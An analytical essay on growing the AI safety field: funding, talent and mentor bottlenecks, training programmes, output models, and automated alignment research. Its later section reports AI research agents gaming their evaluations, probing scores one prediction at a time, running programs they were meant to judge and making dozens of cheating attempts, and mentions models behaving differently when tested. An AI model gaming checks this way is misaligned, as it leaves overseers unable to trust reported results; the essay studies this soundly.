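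Coefficient is also giving more because it expects a wave of new donations and wants organisations to be large enough to use them well. Its AI safety commitments had already doubled in 2025, before the incidents of 2026. Its commitments were unusually large in August, the month after the Hugging Face break-in, but it doesn't list the break-in among its reasons. It had probably been preparing many of those grants for weeks or months.

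The incidents did attract public attention. In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could cause human extinction. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, report that attention to AI risk surged in the following days, helped by AI company heads calling for a slowdown. NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026) links the attention to the resignation and the Hugging Face break-in.

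Neither report gives figures for job applications or hiring, so any claim that the incidents brought people into the field is still a guess. Publications can't be used to test it yet, because researchers submitted their 2026 ICLR and ICML papers before the break-in, and the first conference papers written in response should appear in 2027. Training programmes could provide evidence sooner by publishing how many people applied to each cohort before and after July 2026. They would need to include how much they advertised and how many places they offered, because Coefficient's larger grants could also raise applications.

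## Finding what limits growth now

AI safety now mainly lacks experienced people who can lead research or run an organisation without supervision. The field has plenty of applicants, and its largest funder complains more about a lack of staff than a lack of money. Mentors, research leads, founders and grantmakers (the people who decide what a foundation funds) often come from the same small group, so filling one of these jobs can leave another empty.

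### A test for a binding limit

The binding limit is the input that would add the most research if it alone increased. The training programme MATS is a small example. For its summer 2026 intake, MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports 2,203 applicants, of whom mentors ranked 189 as people they would like to work with. MATS offered places to 126 and put the other 63 on a waiting list. In simplified form:

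places = the smallest of (suitable applicants, mentors × fellows per mentor, budget / cost per fellow)

Doubling the number of applicants would have made selection harder without adding any places. MATS had about 100 mentors, and with about 50 more and the funding to match, it could have taken everyone on the waiting list. The number of suitable applicants might then have become the limit, although the extra mentors would probably have ranked other people too.

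Cost matters as well. Attracting 10% more applicants may take only some advertising, while 10% more research leads could take years to train.

### Many applicants, few people to lead them

Kairos (2026), a non-profit that runs training programmes, received 6,000 applications for the latest round of its research programme SPAR, up from 2,400 six months earlier. It reports that many people said they became interested because of the Hugging Face break-in or Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at hacking. This is better evidence than news coverage that the events of 2026 drew people to the field, though SPAR was also expanding. Many of the extra applications were weak, but the number of strong ones rose too. SPAR expected to accept well over 500 people, or about one applicant in twelve.

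The shortage appears later, when these people need supervision. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and found that a major limit for technical organisations was the number of senior people who could supervise others. A senior researcher can guide only a few juniors before the quality of supervision falls. Employers therefore look for people who need little help, and promising juniors can't get the experience that would make them employable. Some larger organisations had room for more staff, but internal headcount rules prevented them from hiring.

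BlueDot Impact's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* describes the same shortage of people who can lead work independently. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* found far more senior than entry-level titles in job advertisements from eight safety organisations. Only 11 of the 69 advertisements stated a minimum number of years' experience, with a median of four. Most employers in any field would like experienced staff, so the advertisements alone are weak evidence of a shortage. The interviews are stronger evidence because they explain why organisations with money still turn juniors away.

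People from outside AI could relieve part of this shortage. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) argues that project managers and executive coaches can make excellent research managers without being great researchers. It also describes a need for executives who have built teams of 30 or more. If a manager takes over planning and coordination, a senior researcher can use that time to work on scientific questions across more projects.

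*AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers* (2026), by Kairos and the research centre Constellation, argues that a shortage of generalists, such as programme managers, chiefs of staff and founders, has become the main limit on the field's growth. About 20 research fellowships expected to train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, while seven programmes for other roles expected to train about 300. In the two organisations' experience, a research vacancy attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while a generalist vacancy often attracts five or fewer, even when hundreds of people apply.

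Kairos and Constellation were advertising a new programme for generalists at the time, and they based their account on recent hiring by organisations they didn't name. The account is still plausible, because a person who has run projects but never done research has few ways to prove themselves in the field. Ryan Kidd of MATS also says that a shortage of founders, field-builders and grantmakers limits growth, and thinks this shortage has made the field's programmes and job market very elite. The evidence on founders is the weakest, because it is mostly opinions like these.

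### Computing power, access to models and pay

A lack of computing power limits some projects, but money can usually fix that. MATS will raise the monthly computing allowance for a technical fellow from $8,000 in autumn 2026 to as much as $16,000 in winter 2027, two and a half times the fellow's $6,400 stipend. Coefficient Giving now encourages the organisations it funds to ask for bigger computing budgets. These sums pay for experiments on existing models, but training a new model to rival AI companies' best would cost far more.

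Outsiders can do much of the research they publish without access to unreleased models. Even Anthropic's trainees, the Anthropic Fellows, mostly use open models and publicly available services, and over 80% of one early cohort produced papers, according to the University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program*. But some work is possible only inside AI companies, as the people MATS interviewed confirmed. More mentors elsewhere would not produce more of that work.

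Pay affects where people work. *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* (Rumage, 2026) describes a stipend equivalent to about $200,000 a year. MATS pays a stipend of $19,200 for 12 weeks, or $1,600 a week, and also provides housing and food. Kairos offers senior staff a base salary of $140,000 to $195,000 outside the most expensive cities, so a trainee at Anthropic can earn more than a programme head at a non-profit.

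Higher non-profit salaries would increase research mainly by keeping leaders who would otherwise leave, or by attracting people from capabilities research or outside AI, not by moving staff between safety employers.

### The dispute over grantmakers

In May 2026 Luke Muehlhauser, who works on AI governance at Coefficient Giving, argued that AI safety had too few grantmakers (lukeprog, 2026, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*). He wrote that dozens of philanthropists hoped to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance within several years, but that most of that money depended on a tiny number of advisers who could find and check projects.

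Muehlhauser estimated that a new grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. Without that hire, the money would usually sit in an account for another year. According to Coefficient's recruitment post, grantmakers move a lower average of $10 million or more each per year, though many move far more in their first year.

Muehlhauser described three kinds of grants: those that respond to applications, those that renew earlier support, and those that create a new organisation. For the third kind, grantmakers identify a gap and look for a founder. Coefficient had closed one of its open calls for proposals to make time for this slower work. *What's wrong with grantmaking* argues for this approach because a funder that waits for proposals needs each applicant to have a good idea and also be the right person to carry it out, and the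 person with the idea may not be.

The writer Scott Alexander replied that he could immediately name five organisations that could each make good use of an extra $10 million: Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell. He also pointed to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which hires temporary grantmakers, sometimes including him, to investigate for a month or two and then recommend millions of dollars in grants. He argued that Coefficient could use this method if it works, and that if it doesn't, the fund may be doing harm and should stop.

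Alexander also complained that organisations say they desperately need people, yet reject nearly all of the thousands of able people who apply. A comment by a former Coefficient grantmaker had given him the impression that only people with about six years' experience were suitable. Muehlhauser disagreed, saying that Coefficient had hired several successful grantmakers straight from university or graduate school, but that it could take only so many before it needed more experienced managers.

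Muehlhauser gave four reasons why a good organisation might still want money:

- It wants to depend less on Coefficient, and other funders' money is scarcer.
- It could spend more usefully, but the benefit would fall below Coefficient's minimum standard.
- Coefficient funded it recently and can't reconsider every grantee every few months.
- It is waiting for a review.

He added that the new recruits on his team would spend most of their time on strategy and creating organisations. Another commenter noted that Coefficient had already funded almost all of Alexander's five examples, most of them within the past year.

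Other readers questioned whether more grantmakers would help. Marcus Abramovitch extrapolated from McAleese's headcounts to estimate that the field had about 1,400 people. He assumed 50 of them were grantmakers, or one for every 28 people, which seemed plenty to him. A Coefficient grantmaker answered that the comparison should include people who could work on safety if someone funded them. Abramovitch replied that a funder with more money than good projects might do better to have its grantmakers work on projects themselves.

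Aaron Scher reached a similar view by considering four cases, in which money and strong applicants are each either plentiful or scarce. He thought the field had plenty of money and too few strong applicants. In that case, more grantmakers help only if they are good at finding founders and creating projects, and Scher had not seen enough evidence to be confident that they are. Muehlhauser reported strong early success, particularly with founders outside Coefficient's usual networks, but gave no figures.

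Alexander showed that a lack of grantmaker time isn't the only reason money goes unspent. Two of Muehlhauser's four reasons, dependence on one funder and Coefficient's minimum standard, would remain even if Coefficient had all the staff it wanted. The example of MATS also supports Alexander's point that organisations had plans ready. While raising money for MATS's 2026 programmes, Kidd said it was well funded by Coefficient but wanted to add an autumn cohort, expand its other cohorts and start a residency for independent researchers. By the end of the year, MATS was running or recruiting for all of these.

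But Alexander's five examples total only $50 million, which two new grantmakers could give out in a year by Muehlhauser's estimate. That is little compared with the roughly $1 billion that Coefficient expected to give in 2026, or the tens of billions that might follow. The examples show that some good grants remain, but not that a funder could spend all of that money well without more staff.

Muehlhauser's strongest argument is about delay. Reviewing existing grantees and creating organisations both take time, and a year's delay matters more if powerful AI may arrive within a few years. He didn't show that a capable person does more good as a grantmaker than as a research lead. At Resolution's estimated cost of $450,000 to $1.3 million per person, $30 million could add 23 to 67 people for a year, but only if they were available to hire and someone could lead them.

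Coefficient's own hiring suggests that it was short of experienced managers, much like the research groups it funds. More than 1,500 people applied for its grantmaking and generalist jobs, according to a rejection email that one commenter quoted. Asked why Coefficient didn't hire the runner-up when its first choice declined, Muehlhauser said it sometimes did, but many candidates fell below its standard and managers' time was scarce too. Critics found this a weak reason to leave millions of dollars unspent.

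Procedure was also part of the problem. Coefficient Giving later simplified its approvals and gave much more, which supports readers' earlier suggestion that reviews be less exhaustive. Even after those changes, it said staff time was the main thing stopping it from doing more.

### From a course to a job

A newcomer might begin with a BlueDot Impact course, which takes 25 to 40 hours, and then learn practical skills at ARENA, a four- to five-week bootcamp. SPAR offers a first research project, and MATS offers a full-time one that is sometimes extended by 6 to 12 months. Few people take every step, and some skip straight to a fellowship.

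*AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) cites acceptance rates of roughly 3% to 10% at selective full-time programmes and closer to 20% at part-time remote ones. The table gives the latest figures for four programmes. The costs cover only stipends and computing.

| Programme | Intake | Acceptance rate | Cost per person | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot courses | Over 10,000 people so far | – | – | 25% of graduates in "impactful roles" within six months |
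| SPAR | Over 500 in the latest round | About 8% | – | About 80 people in full-time jobs after any Kairos programme |
| MATS | 126 offers, summer 2026 | 5.7% | Up to $67,200, winter 2027 | 75% of pre-2026 alumni in AI safety or security |
| Anthropic Fellows | About 30, from the acceptance rate | About 1.6% | About $125,000 for four months | Over 35% joined Anthropic to work on safety |

BlueDot has grown fastest, from 400 participants in 2022 to 900 in 2023 and 3,500 in 2024, and has raised $71 million. If 25% of its 10,000 alumni had gone into full-time safety work, that would be 2,500 people. But BlueDot's Dewi Erwan estimated in October 2026 that only two to three thousand people in total worked full-time on making AI go well. So BlueDot's "impactful roles" must include other kinds of work, or the 25% must describe only some of its graduates.

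Many MATS fellows would probably have entered the field anyway, so a better test than the 75% figure would be to compare the later careers of the 63 people on the 2026 waiting list with those of the fellows ranked just above them. The people on the waiting list had also impressed a mentor, so the difference would roughly measure what the programme adds.

Alumni surveys can exaggerate success because people with good news are more likely to reply. In a 2025 survey with 123 replies, MATS found that 83% to 100% of respondents from each recent cohort worked at an AI safety organisation, above the 75% it reports for alumni in general. The survey's job categories must also overlap or contain errors, because 94% of respondents from the newest cohort were at a safety organisation and 100% were at a leading AI company.

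The same survey suggests why employers value the programme. Respondents mentioned better skills most often (32), but they also mentioned a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from their mentor (21). This fits MATS's interviews with employers, who said they relied most on having worked with a candidate or on the word of someone they trusted. A programme that identifies good researchers saves employers time even when it teaches those researchers little, but it adds less research than one that trains people who would otherwise have done something else.

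Three months may still be too short to tell whether someone can work independently. Some employers in the MATS interviews wanted longer evaluations, while others suggested four-week trials that could screen four to five times as many people but would produce less research. MATS has started a residency for researchers with their own agendas, with up to 30 places a year. Residents earn $155,000 to $285,000 a year, according to Larkin, and stay for 6 to 24 months. Thirty residents could increase the field's capacity more than several hundred extra beginners if many of the residents go on to lead teams.

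### Kairos's $50 million expansion

Coefficient has also funded recruitment, giving Kairos $50 million for two years. Kairos had three employees in January 2026 and 12 when it announced the grant, and it planned to have 18 by the end of the year. Even if all 18 earned $270,000, the top of its range for senior staff in the San Francisco Bay Area, salaries would come to less than a fifth of the $25 million available each year. That leaves most of the money for programmes and new projects.

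Kairos will expand SPAR and its support for university groups, and hire research managers to help newer mentors. It will run more workshops, which it considers the best way to persuade people who already know about AI safety to work on it full-time. Kairos Labs, an incubator for new organisations, is due to open in early 2027. Another project, Talent Commons, is a shared database of applicants and programme participants who agree to be listed, so that one organisation can find people another has turned down.

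These plans address different limits. More university groups will mainly produce more applicants, and the field already has many. Research managers, the incubator and the shared database are more promising because they could help organisations employ people who are already interested.

The 80 people whom Kairos traced to full-time jobs came from programmes run by a very small team. MATS estimates that each additional fellow costs $40,800. If 75% of those fellows go on to work in the field, each placement costs $54,400, and $50 million would pay for about 920 placements, more than eleven times as many as Kairos has found so far. Kairos may not need to match that number if it helps create organisations that employ people trained by other programmes.

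Kairos once thought its most promising early-career participants would take one to three years to make a useful contribution, but now estimates five to nine months. That estimate covers only the best tenth or so of SPAR participants and the best third of university organisers. Some of them move into the field quickly by leaving university or a well-paid job, so their speed may not be typical of a much larger intake.

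### How many entrants the field needs

A simple model separates the people already in a field (the stock) from those who join and leave (the flows):

next year's staff = this year's staff × (1 − exit rate) + entrants

Suppose a field of 600 technical staff is to grow by 26% in a year, to 756, and 10% of its staff leave each year. After departures it has 540 staff, so it needs 216 entrants. The 10% is an assumption, because there seems to be no published exit rate for the whole field. At 5% the field would need 186 entrants, and at 20% it would need 276. To keep growing by 26% a year, the field also needs 26% more entrants each year, which at the 10% exit rate means 272 in the second year.

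The research fellowships have 2,000 to 2,500 places in 2026, about ten times the 216 entrants needed. Many fellows study policy, attend part-time or take more than one programme, but even a small share of them could fill the technical jobs. A shortage of training places is therefore not limiting growth to 26%.

The demand on mentors during the fellowships also appears modest. If all 216 entrants came through programmes like MATS and 75% of fellows stayed in the field, the programmes would need 288 fellows. MATS's *Winter 2026* promises each fellow at least one hour a week with a mentor. Over 12 weeks, that comes to 3,456 hours, or about as much as two people work in a year. Many mentors give more time, and the larger demand comes when the fellows start work.

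Fast growth leaves fewer experienced people to help each newcomer. If a field has grown at rate g and lost a share x of its staff each year, the share of its current staff who have been there at least three years is:

experienced share = ((1 − x) / (1 + g))³

The table applies this to 600 people, with 10% leaving each year whatever their experience.

| Growth per year | Entrants needed next year | Staff with three years' experience | Newer colleagues for each of them |
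|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 120 | 329 (55%) | 0.8 |
| 26% | 216 | 219 (36%) | 1.7 |
| 50% | 360 | 130 (22%) | 3.6 |
| 100% | 660 | 55 (9%) | 10 |

Suppose each newcomer needs four hours a week from an experienced colleague during the first year, and only a quarter of experienced staff are able and willing to supervise. At 26% growth, each supervisor would spend about 16 hours a week on newcomers. At 50% growth, each would spend 44 hours, more than a full working week.

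These last two assumptions are invented, but the model shows why doubling the number of applicants does so little. Recruiting experienced researchers from other fields would help much more because they could supervise sooner. Keeping people longer would also help much more. Cutting the exit rate from 10% to 5% would leave 257 experienced staff instead of 219, and those 38 extra people are more than a full year's intake at the MATS residency.

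### The case against growing faster

Critics have worried for years that training programmes expand faster than the number of jobs they lead to. Kidd (2023), in *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*, replied that alumni would found organisations and that the field would grow. Both have happened to some extent. MATS reports that 10% of its pre-2025 alumni founded safety organisations or teams, including Apollo and Timaeus. But fellows still far outnumber technical vacancies, and many rejected applicants have spent hours on forms and tests for jobs they had almost no chance of getting.

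The most serious objection is that the work would get worse. With 50% growth, each person with three years' experience would have three to four less experienced colleagues. Weak projects would also take time that supervisors and reviewers could have spent improving better ones. Kairos and Constellation already see smaller returns from additional researchers, especially those outside the top 10%.

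One answer is that nobody can reliably pick the top 10% in advance. A field that accepts only obvious talent will miss people whose ability appears after they have had a chance to do research, and employers say they can't judge from a short project whether someone can work independently. This is a good argument for offering more short trials, but a weaker one for hiring everyone who completes a trial, since each permanent hire needs supervision for much longer.

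Growth could also make the field lose focus. New organisations may choose topics that are easy to publish or fund, and staff who don't share the original concern about very capable AI may prefer ordinary product safety. Employers try to prevent this by hiring people who already know the field and care about its aims, which is one reason so few candidates for generalist jobs seem suitable. Kidd would prefer a much broader field and doesn't think a researcher needs a PhD. Hiring outsiders to choose research directions puts the field's aims at much more risk than hiring them for finance or legal work, where the risk is small.

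Finally, some people trained in safety go on to do capabilities research. A 2024 survey of MATS alumni found three such people. Kidd estimated that one safety researcher makes up for the harm done by five to ten capabilities researchers, but this is a guess by someone who runs a training programme.

The case for MATS doesn't depend on that estimate. If 75% of its alumni work on safety and all the others worked on capabilities, the programme would be harmful overall only if each capabilities researcher did more than three times as much harm as a safety researcher does good. If half of those in safety would have worked on it anyway, the threshold falls to one and a half times. That is less reassuring, but far fewer than 25% of alumni seem to work on capabilities.

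Surveys soon after a fellowship could miss later moves from safety to capabilities work, which do more damage. A safety researcher with five years at an AI company is more valuable to a capabilities team than a recent fellow, and their departure also loses the field one of its few potential supervisors. Training programmes could track these moves by checking the same alumni's jobs every year and recording when each one left safety work.

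## Estimating how much research more people produce

Doubling the number of alignment researchers would probably about double the number of papers, but it would less than double the rate of progress on alignment. AI systems could add more research than new staff do, as long as people can check the results.

### Lotka's law

A headcount gives every researcher equal weight, although some publish far more than others. In 1926 the statistician Alfred Lotka described the pattern with a formula:

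Y = C / X^n

Y is the number of people who have published X articles, C is the number who have published exactly one, and n sets how steeply the numbers fall. In most fields n is close to 2. McAleese fitted the formula to six months of posts on the Alignment Forum and got C = 80 and n = 2.3, which gives these figures:

| Posts per author | Authors | Posts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0 | 80 |
| 2 | 16.2 | 32 |
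| 3 | 6.4 | 19 |
| 4 | 3.3 | 13 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 10 |
| 6 | 1.3 | 8 |
| Total | 109.2 | 162 |

The table stops at six because the formula predicts less than one author with seven posts. (McAleese took 80 from the number of people who had posted at all, not the number who had posted once. Correcting this would shrink the table by about a quarter.)

Adding up the posts gives:

total posts = C × (1 + 1/2^(n−1) + 1/3^(n−1) + …)

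C multiplies everything in the brackets, so doubling C doubles the number of authors at each post count and therefore the total. A larger field can also include rarer, more prolific authors. With C = 160, the formula predicts at least one author with nine posts, and extending the table that far makes the total 2.2 times the original.

This result depends on newcomers being as productive as existing researchers. Lotka's law describes how output varies within a field at one time, so we can't use it to check this. If newcomers each wrote half as many posts, doubling the number of people would raise output by only 50%. Proportional growth is still a reasonable starting assumption, because doubling the number of new authors multiplied new papers by between 1.7 and 2.6 in the six fields that Bettencourt and colleagues modelled.

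Early alignment research output grew faster than the number of researchers. *Understanding AI Alignment Research*, which McAleese cited, found that forum posts and preprints rose from fewer than 20 in 2017 to more than 400 in 2022. That is growth of over 82% a year, compared with 28% for the number of researchers in McAleese's model. Some of the extra posts must have come from people outside McAleese's count, and posting on the forum also became more common.

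### Price's law

Price's law, named after Derek de Solla Price, is the claim that half of a field's output comes from the square root of the number of contributors. In a field of 400 people, 20 would produce half of the work.

McAleese's 2022 post originally used this law to argue that output grows linearly while the number of contributors grows exponentially. A reader corrected this, pointing out that the square root of an exponential is still an exponential, with half the growth rate in the exponent. If the number of researchers grows by 28% a year, its square root grows by about 13% a year.

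Even the 13% depends on an extra assumption, because Price's law describes how a field's output is divided, not how large it is. Suppose a field grows from 400 people to 1,600, so the group that produces half the work grows from 20 to 40. Under Price's law, total output could double, if each member of that group produces as much as before, or quadruple along with the headcount, if each produces twice as much.

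The two laws agree only roughly. Under Price's law, the most prolific authors, as many as the square root of the total number, should write 50% of the posts whatever the field's size. In the table above, that group is about ten of the 109 authors, and they write 26% of the posts. Their share rises to 57% if the formula continues without a limit on posts per person, so that a few people write dozens. In a field a hundred times larger, also without a limit, the group's share would fall to about 33%.

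Neither law measures the value of the work. One post that introduces a useful method may matter more than fifty that apply it, so a field could depend on its few best researchers even more than these figures suggest.

### From output to progress

McAleese warned that more posts would not necessarily mean faster progress, and that extra researchers help most when they can split a large problem into parts. For example, ten teams can test a training method on ten kinds of misbehaviour at once. Working out what honesty would mean for a very capable system is much harder to divide, because each step depends on the one before.

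Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, shows how much the indivisible part matters. If a share p of the work can be divided among N people and the rest has to be done in sequence, then:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

When 80% of a project can be divided among people, ten people finish it 3.6 times as fast as one person, and no number of people can finish it more than five times as fast. More people can still help with the remaining 20%, which has to be done in sequence, if one of them has an idea that nobody else would have had. McAleese expected a larger field to contain more such people.

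Progress may also become harder as a field uses up its easier ideas. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) measured research productivity as the percentage improvement in a result divided by the number of researchers working on it. Doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Research productivity fell by about 7% a year for chips and about 5% a year across the American economy.

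If research productivity in alignment also fell by 7% a year, a field whose staff grew by 30% a year would increase its rate of progress by about 21% a year (1.30 × 0.93). But there are good reasons not to apply the figure for chips directly to alignment. Chips had been improving for years when the data begin, and their density is easy to measure, whereas alignment has no agreed measure of progress. Young fields can also become more productive at first. In Bloom and colleagues' data on cancer research, productivity rose from 1975 until the mid-1980s and then fell.

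Alignment researchers probably became more productive when they gained capable models to experiment on. But their problem is also changing, because each generation of models can do more and may fail in new ways. Models might also recognise a test and behave differently during it, a problem chip designers never faced. The 7% is best treated as a reason to consider constant productivity an optimistic assumption over a decade, not as a forecast for the next two or three years.

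### What AI systems do in a research project

Automated alignment research is alignment research in which AI systems do a large part of the work. In a typical project, someone first chooses a question and decides what would count as an answer. The researchers then read earlier work, propose a method, write code, run experiments, interpret the results and choose what to try next. AI agents can now do all of these later steps, though not equally well.

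AI models are strongest when the goal and the scoring method are fixed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which Claude models try to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

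Anthropic also tested models' judgement, using 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn during a project. Models saw only the work up to that point and suggested the next step. Another model, which knew how the session had ended, then compared their suggestions with the researcher's choice. It preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64% of the time. But on 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice had been good, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

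In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and it covers all of the company's AI research and development, so Claude's share of alignment research could be higher or lower.

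If the 26% of work took no human time and people did the other 74% as before, the same staff could produce at most 1.35 times as much (1 / 0.74). The actual gain could be larger because AI also speeds up the work that people lead, or smaller because supervising the AI takes time.

### Experiments with automated alignment researchers

The most detailed public experiment concerns weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model with only a weaker model's judgements to learn from. It is a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than they are. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used two small open models and a dataset in which the models had to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. They scored each method by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

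PGR = (student's score − weak teacher's score) / (ceiling − weak teacher's score)

The ceiling is the strong model's score after training on the correct answers. A PGR of 0 means the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it reached the ceiling.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then worked in parallel for five days, each in its own isolated computing environment, and shared their findings on a forum. They reached a PGR of 0.97 after 800 combined hours of work, which cost about $18,000.

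The agents did better when the researchers gave each one a different, loosely worded direction to explore. Without these directions, they soon converged on a few similar ideas. They did worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence of planning, coding and testing, because it stopped them from trying a small experiment before committing to a large one. The benefit of assigned directions suggests that people can add a lot by choosing them, even when they do none of the experiments.

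The 0.97 score overstates how useful the results were. The agents could submit an unlimited number of answers for scoring, so they could adapt their methods to the test. Their best method also worked on math and coding problems, but another failed on coding. The team tried a third method, which had scored 0.78, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance.

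The agents also cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted. Some worked out correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. Others noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right and used it, or ran the programs they were supposed to judge. Wen and colleagues blocked some of these tricks, but the agents found new ones. The researchers conclude that the main difficulty in alignment research is shifting from having and testing ideas to designing tests that agents can't exploit.

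In a later experiment, Anthropic gave Claude ten alignment failures to fix, including deception, violations of privacy and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Claude searched the literature, proposed methods, trained models and tested them. The researchers didn't allow it to copy its own behaviour into the models, and they rejected methods that damaged the models' other abilities. A monitoring agent read each proposal before it was run.

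Claude closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score on the ten problems. The best methods also worked on tests that Claude had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. On deception, Claude closed an average of 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for six experienced safety researchers.

That comparison favours Claude because the experiment's 28 human researchers had up to eight hours each and could not revise their proposals after seeing results, while Claude made more than 150 attempts in one of its runs on deception. Its best method there was only 20% better than the best human proposal, so at least one human proposal was much better than the human average. Anthropic treats the result mainly as evidence that Claude could find promising methods for people to refine.

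In the most important part of the experiment, Anthropic asked Claude Sonnet 5 to fix an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable, production-grade model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. The winning solution used just over 2,000 training examples. Sonnet 5 may have done better than Wen and colleagues because it worked directly on the large model, while they had tried to transfer a method from small models to a large one.

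The agents still sometimes tried to cheat. Claude Opus 4.8 found attempts in 39 of about 1,600 records of their work (2.4%), and it may have missed others. The benchmarks covered narrow failures, so a model could pass them all and still behave badly in situations they didn't test. Anthropic also didn't test whether the improvements would survive further training on other tasks.

### Using theory to filter the results

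If agents can produce ideas faster than people can judge them, the field needs better ways to discard the bad ones. Resolution, the non-profit with a grant of up to $160 million, has built its plans around this problem. It argues that theory lets researchers automate more of the work, because a proof can rule an idea in or out more decisively than an experiment. It says "a proof is worth a thousand experiments", and that even an incomplete proof is worth hundreds.

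Theory and experiments also produce different kinds of error, so using both should catch more false progress than using either alone. As an invented example, suppose agents propose 1,000 ideas, of which 10 are good. An experimental test that passes 90% of the good ideas and 10% of the bad ones leaves 108 ideas, of which 9 are good. Adding a theoretical check that is just as accurate, with independent errors, leaves about 18 ideas, of which about 8 are good. The second check raises the share of good ideas from 8% to 45%.

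Resolution gives two reasons for starting now. AI agents became much better at writing and running experiments from late 2025, and AI systems have begun to produce new mathematics, including a disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. Resolution expects to begin with ordinary tools, such as having one company's model check the work of another company's model. People would guide the work closely at first.

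A correct proof can be useless if it starts from the wrong definition. Someone might prove that a training method produces honest answers, using a definition of honesty that lets a model hide information by leaving it out. Resolution acknowledges that choosing definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics and that models are worse at this than the best researchers. Its proofs will also rest on simplified assumptions about training, so they will need experimental support. The argument for theory is strongest for questions that people have already stated precisely, and much of alignment has not yet been stated that way.

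*Resolution* doubts that automation will work in time, even if the AI systems aren't secretly working against their developers. Some mistakes are very hard to catch when a project depends on a researcher's sense of what is promising.

### Would alignment gain more than capabilities?

Automation could make a small field much larger without hiring. Wen and colleagues' agents cost about $22 an hour, so $10 million would buy around 455,000 hours, or 227 years of full-time work at 2,000 hours a year. At Resolution's costs, the same money would employ between 8 and 22 people for a year. An hour of an agent's work isn't worth as much as an hour of a good researcher's, but it doesn't need to be, because the same money buys at least ten times as many hours. Funders who can't find enough qualified people to hire could spend some of their money on agents instead.

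Capabilities researchers can use the same agents. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). Its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and the estimate fell to 1.4 times when it included other companies' models. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

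Speeding up alignment and capabilities research equally would leave alignment no further ahead. Suppose very powerful AI would take six years to develop at the old pace of capabilities research, but existing AI doubles that pace, so it takes three. If alignment researchers also work twice as fast, they would do six years' worth of research in that time, the same as before. If they work only 1.5 times as fast, they would do 4.5 years' worth, a quarter less. Even if both speed up equally, there would be half as much time for anything AI can't speed up, such as passing laws or giving new researchers experience.

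Researchers also disagree about how much progress speeds up when people work faster, because experiments need computing power as well as people. Anthropic argued that doubling the pace of overall progress would take a productivity gain about ten times the one it had observed among its staff. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that people working about five times as fast would be enough. Both figures are for AI progress in general. Faster work might help alignment more, because many alignment experiments use small models and need relatively little computing power.

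However, capabilities researchers usually have clearer scores to improve, and AI companies can give their agents far more computing power than a non-profit can afford. CSET's workshop report *When AI Builds AI* concludes that existing evidence is too weak to measure or forecast automated AI research, and that most of what outsiders know comes from what companies choose to publish. At present, automation probably helps alignment work with good benchmarks more than alignment work without them, but nobody has shown that it helps alignment more than capabilities.

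### When people must review everything

Human checking could limit alignment research even if agents become very productive. Anthropic found that human review became a bottleneck as Claude wrote more of the company's code. AI-assisted papers have also strained arXiv's volunteer moderators.

The time people spend checking work affects how much AI increases their output. Suppose a project takes people 100 hours, plus 20 hours to review the work. An AI system then does half of the work, and people still review everything. If AI work is as quick to check as human work, the project takes 70 hours of people's time instead of 120: 50 for their share of the work and 20 for review. The same staff can then complete 1.7 times as many projects.

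Checking AI work may take longer, because a reviewer can't rely on knowing the author's habits and may have to look for cheating. In general:

output multiple = (1 + r) / ((1 − a)(1 + r) + a × q)

Here a is the share of tasks that AI does, r is the time needed to review human work divided by the time needed to do it, and q is the time needed to review AI work divided by the time a person would have taken to do the task. The table uses r = 0.2 and assumes people don't have to wait for the AI or for computing power.

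| Time to check AI work, compared with doing it | AI does 50% of tasks | AI does 90% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No checking | ×2.0 | ×10.0 |
| 20% | ×1.7 | ×4.0 |
| 50% | ×1.4 | ×2.1 |
| 100% | ×1.1 | ×1.2 |

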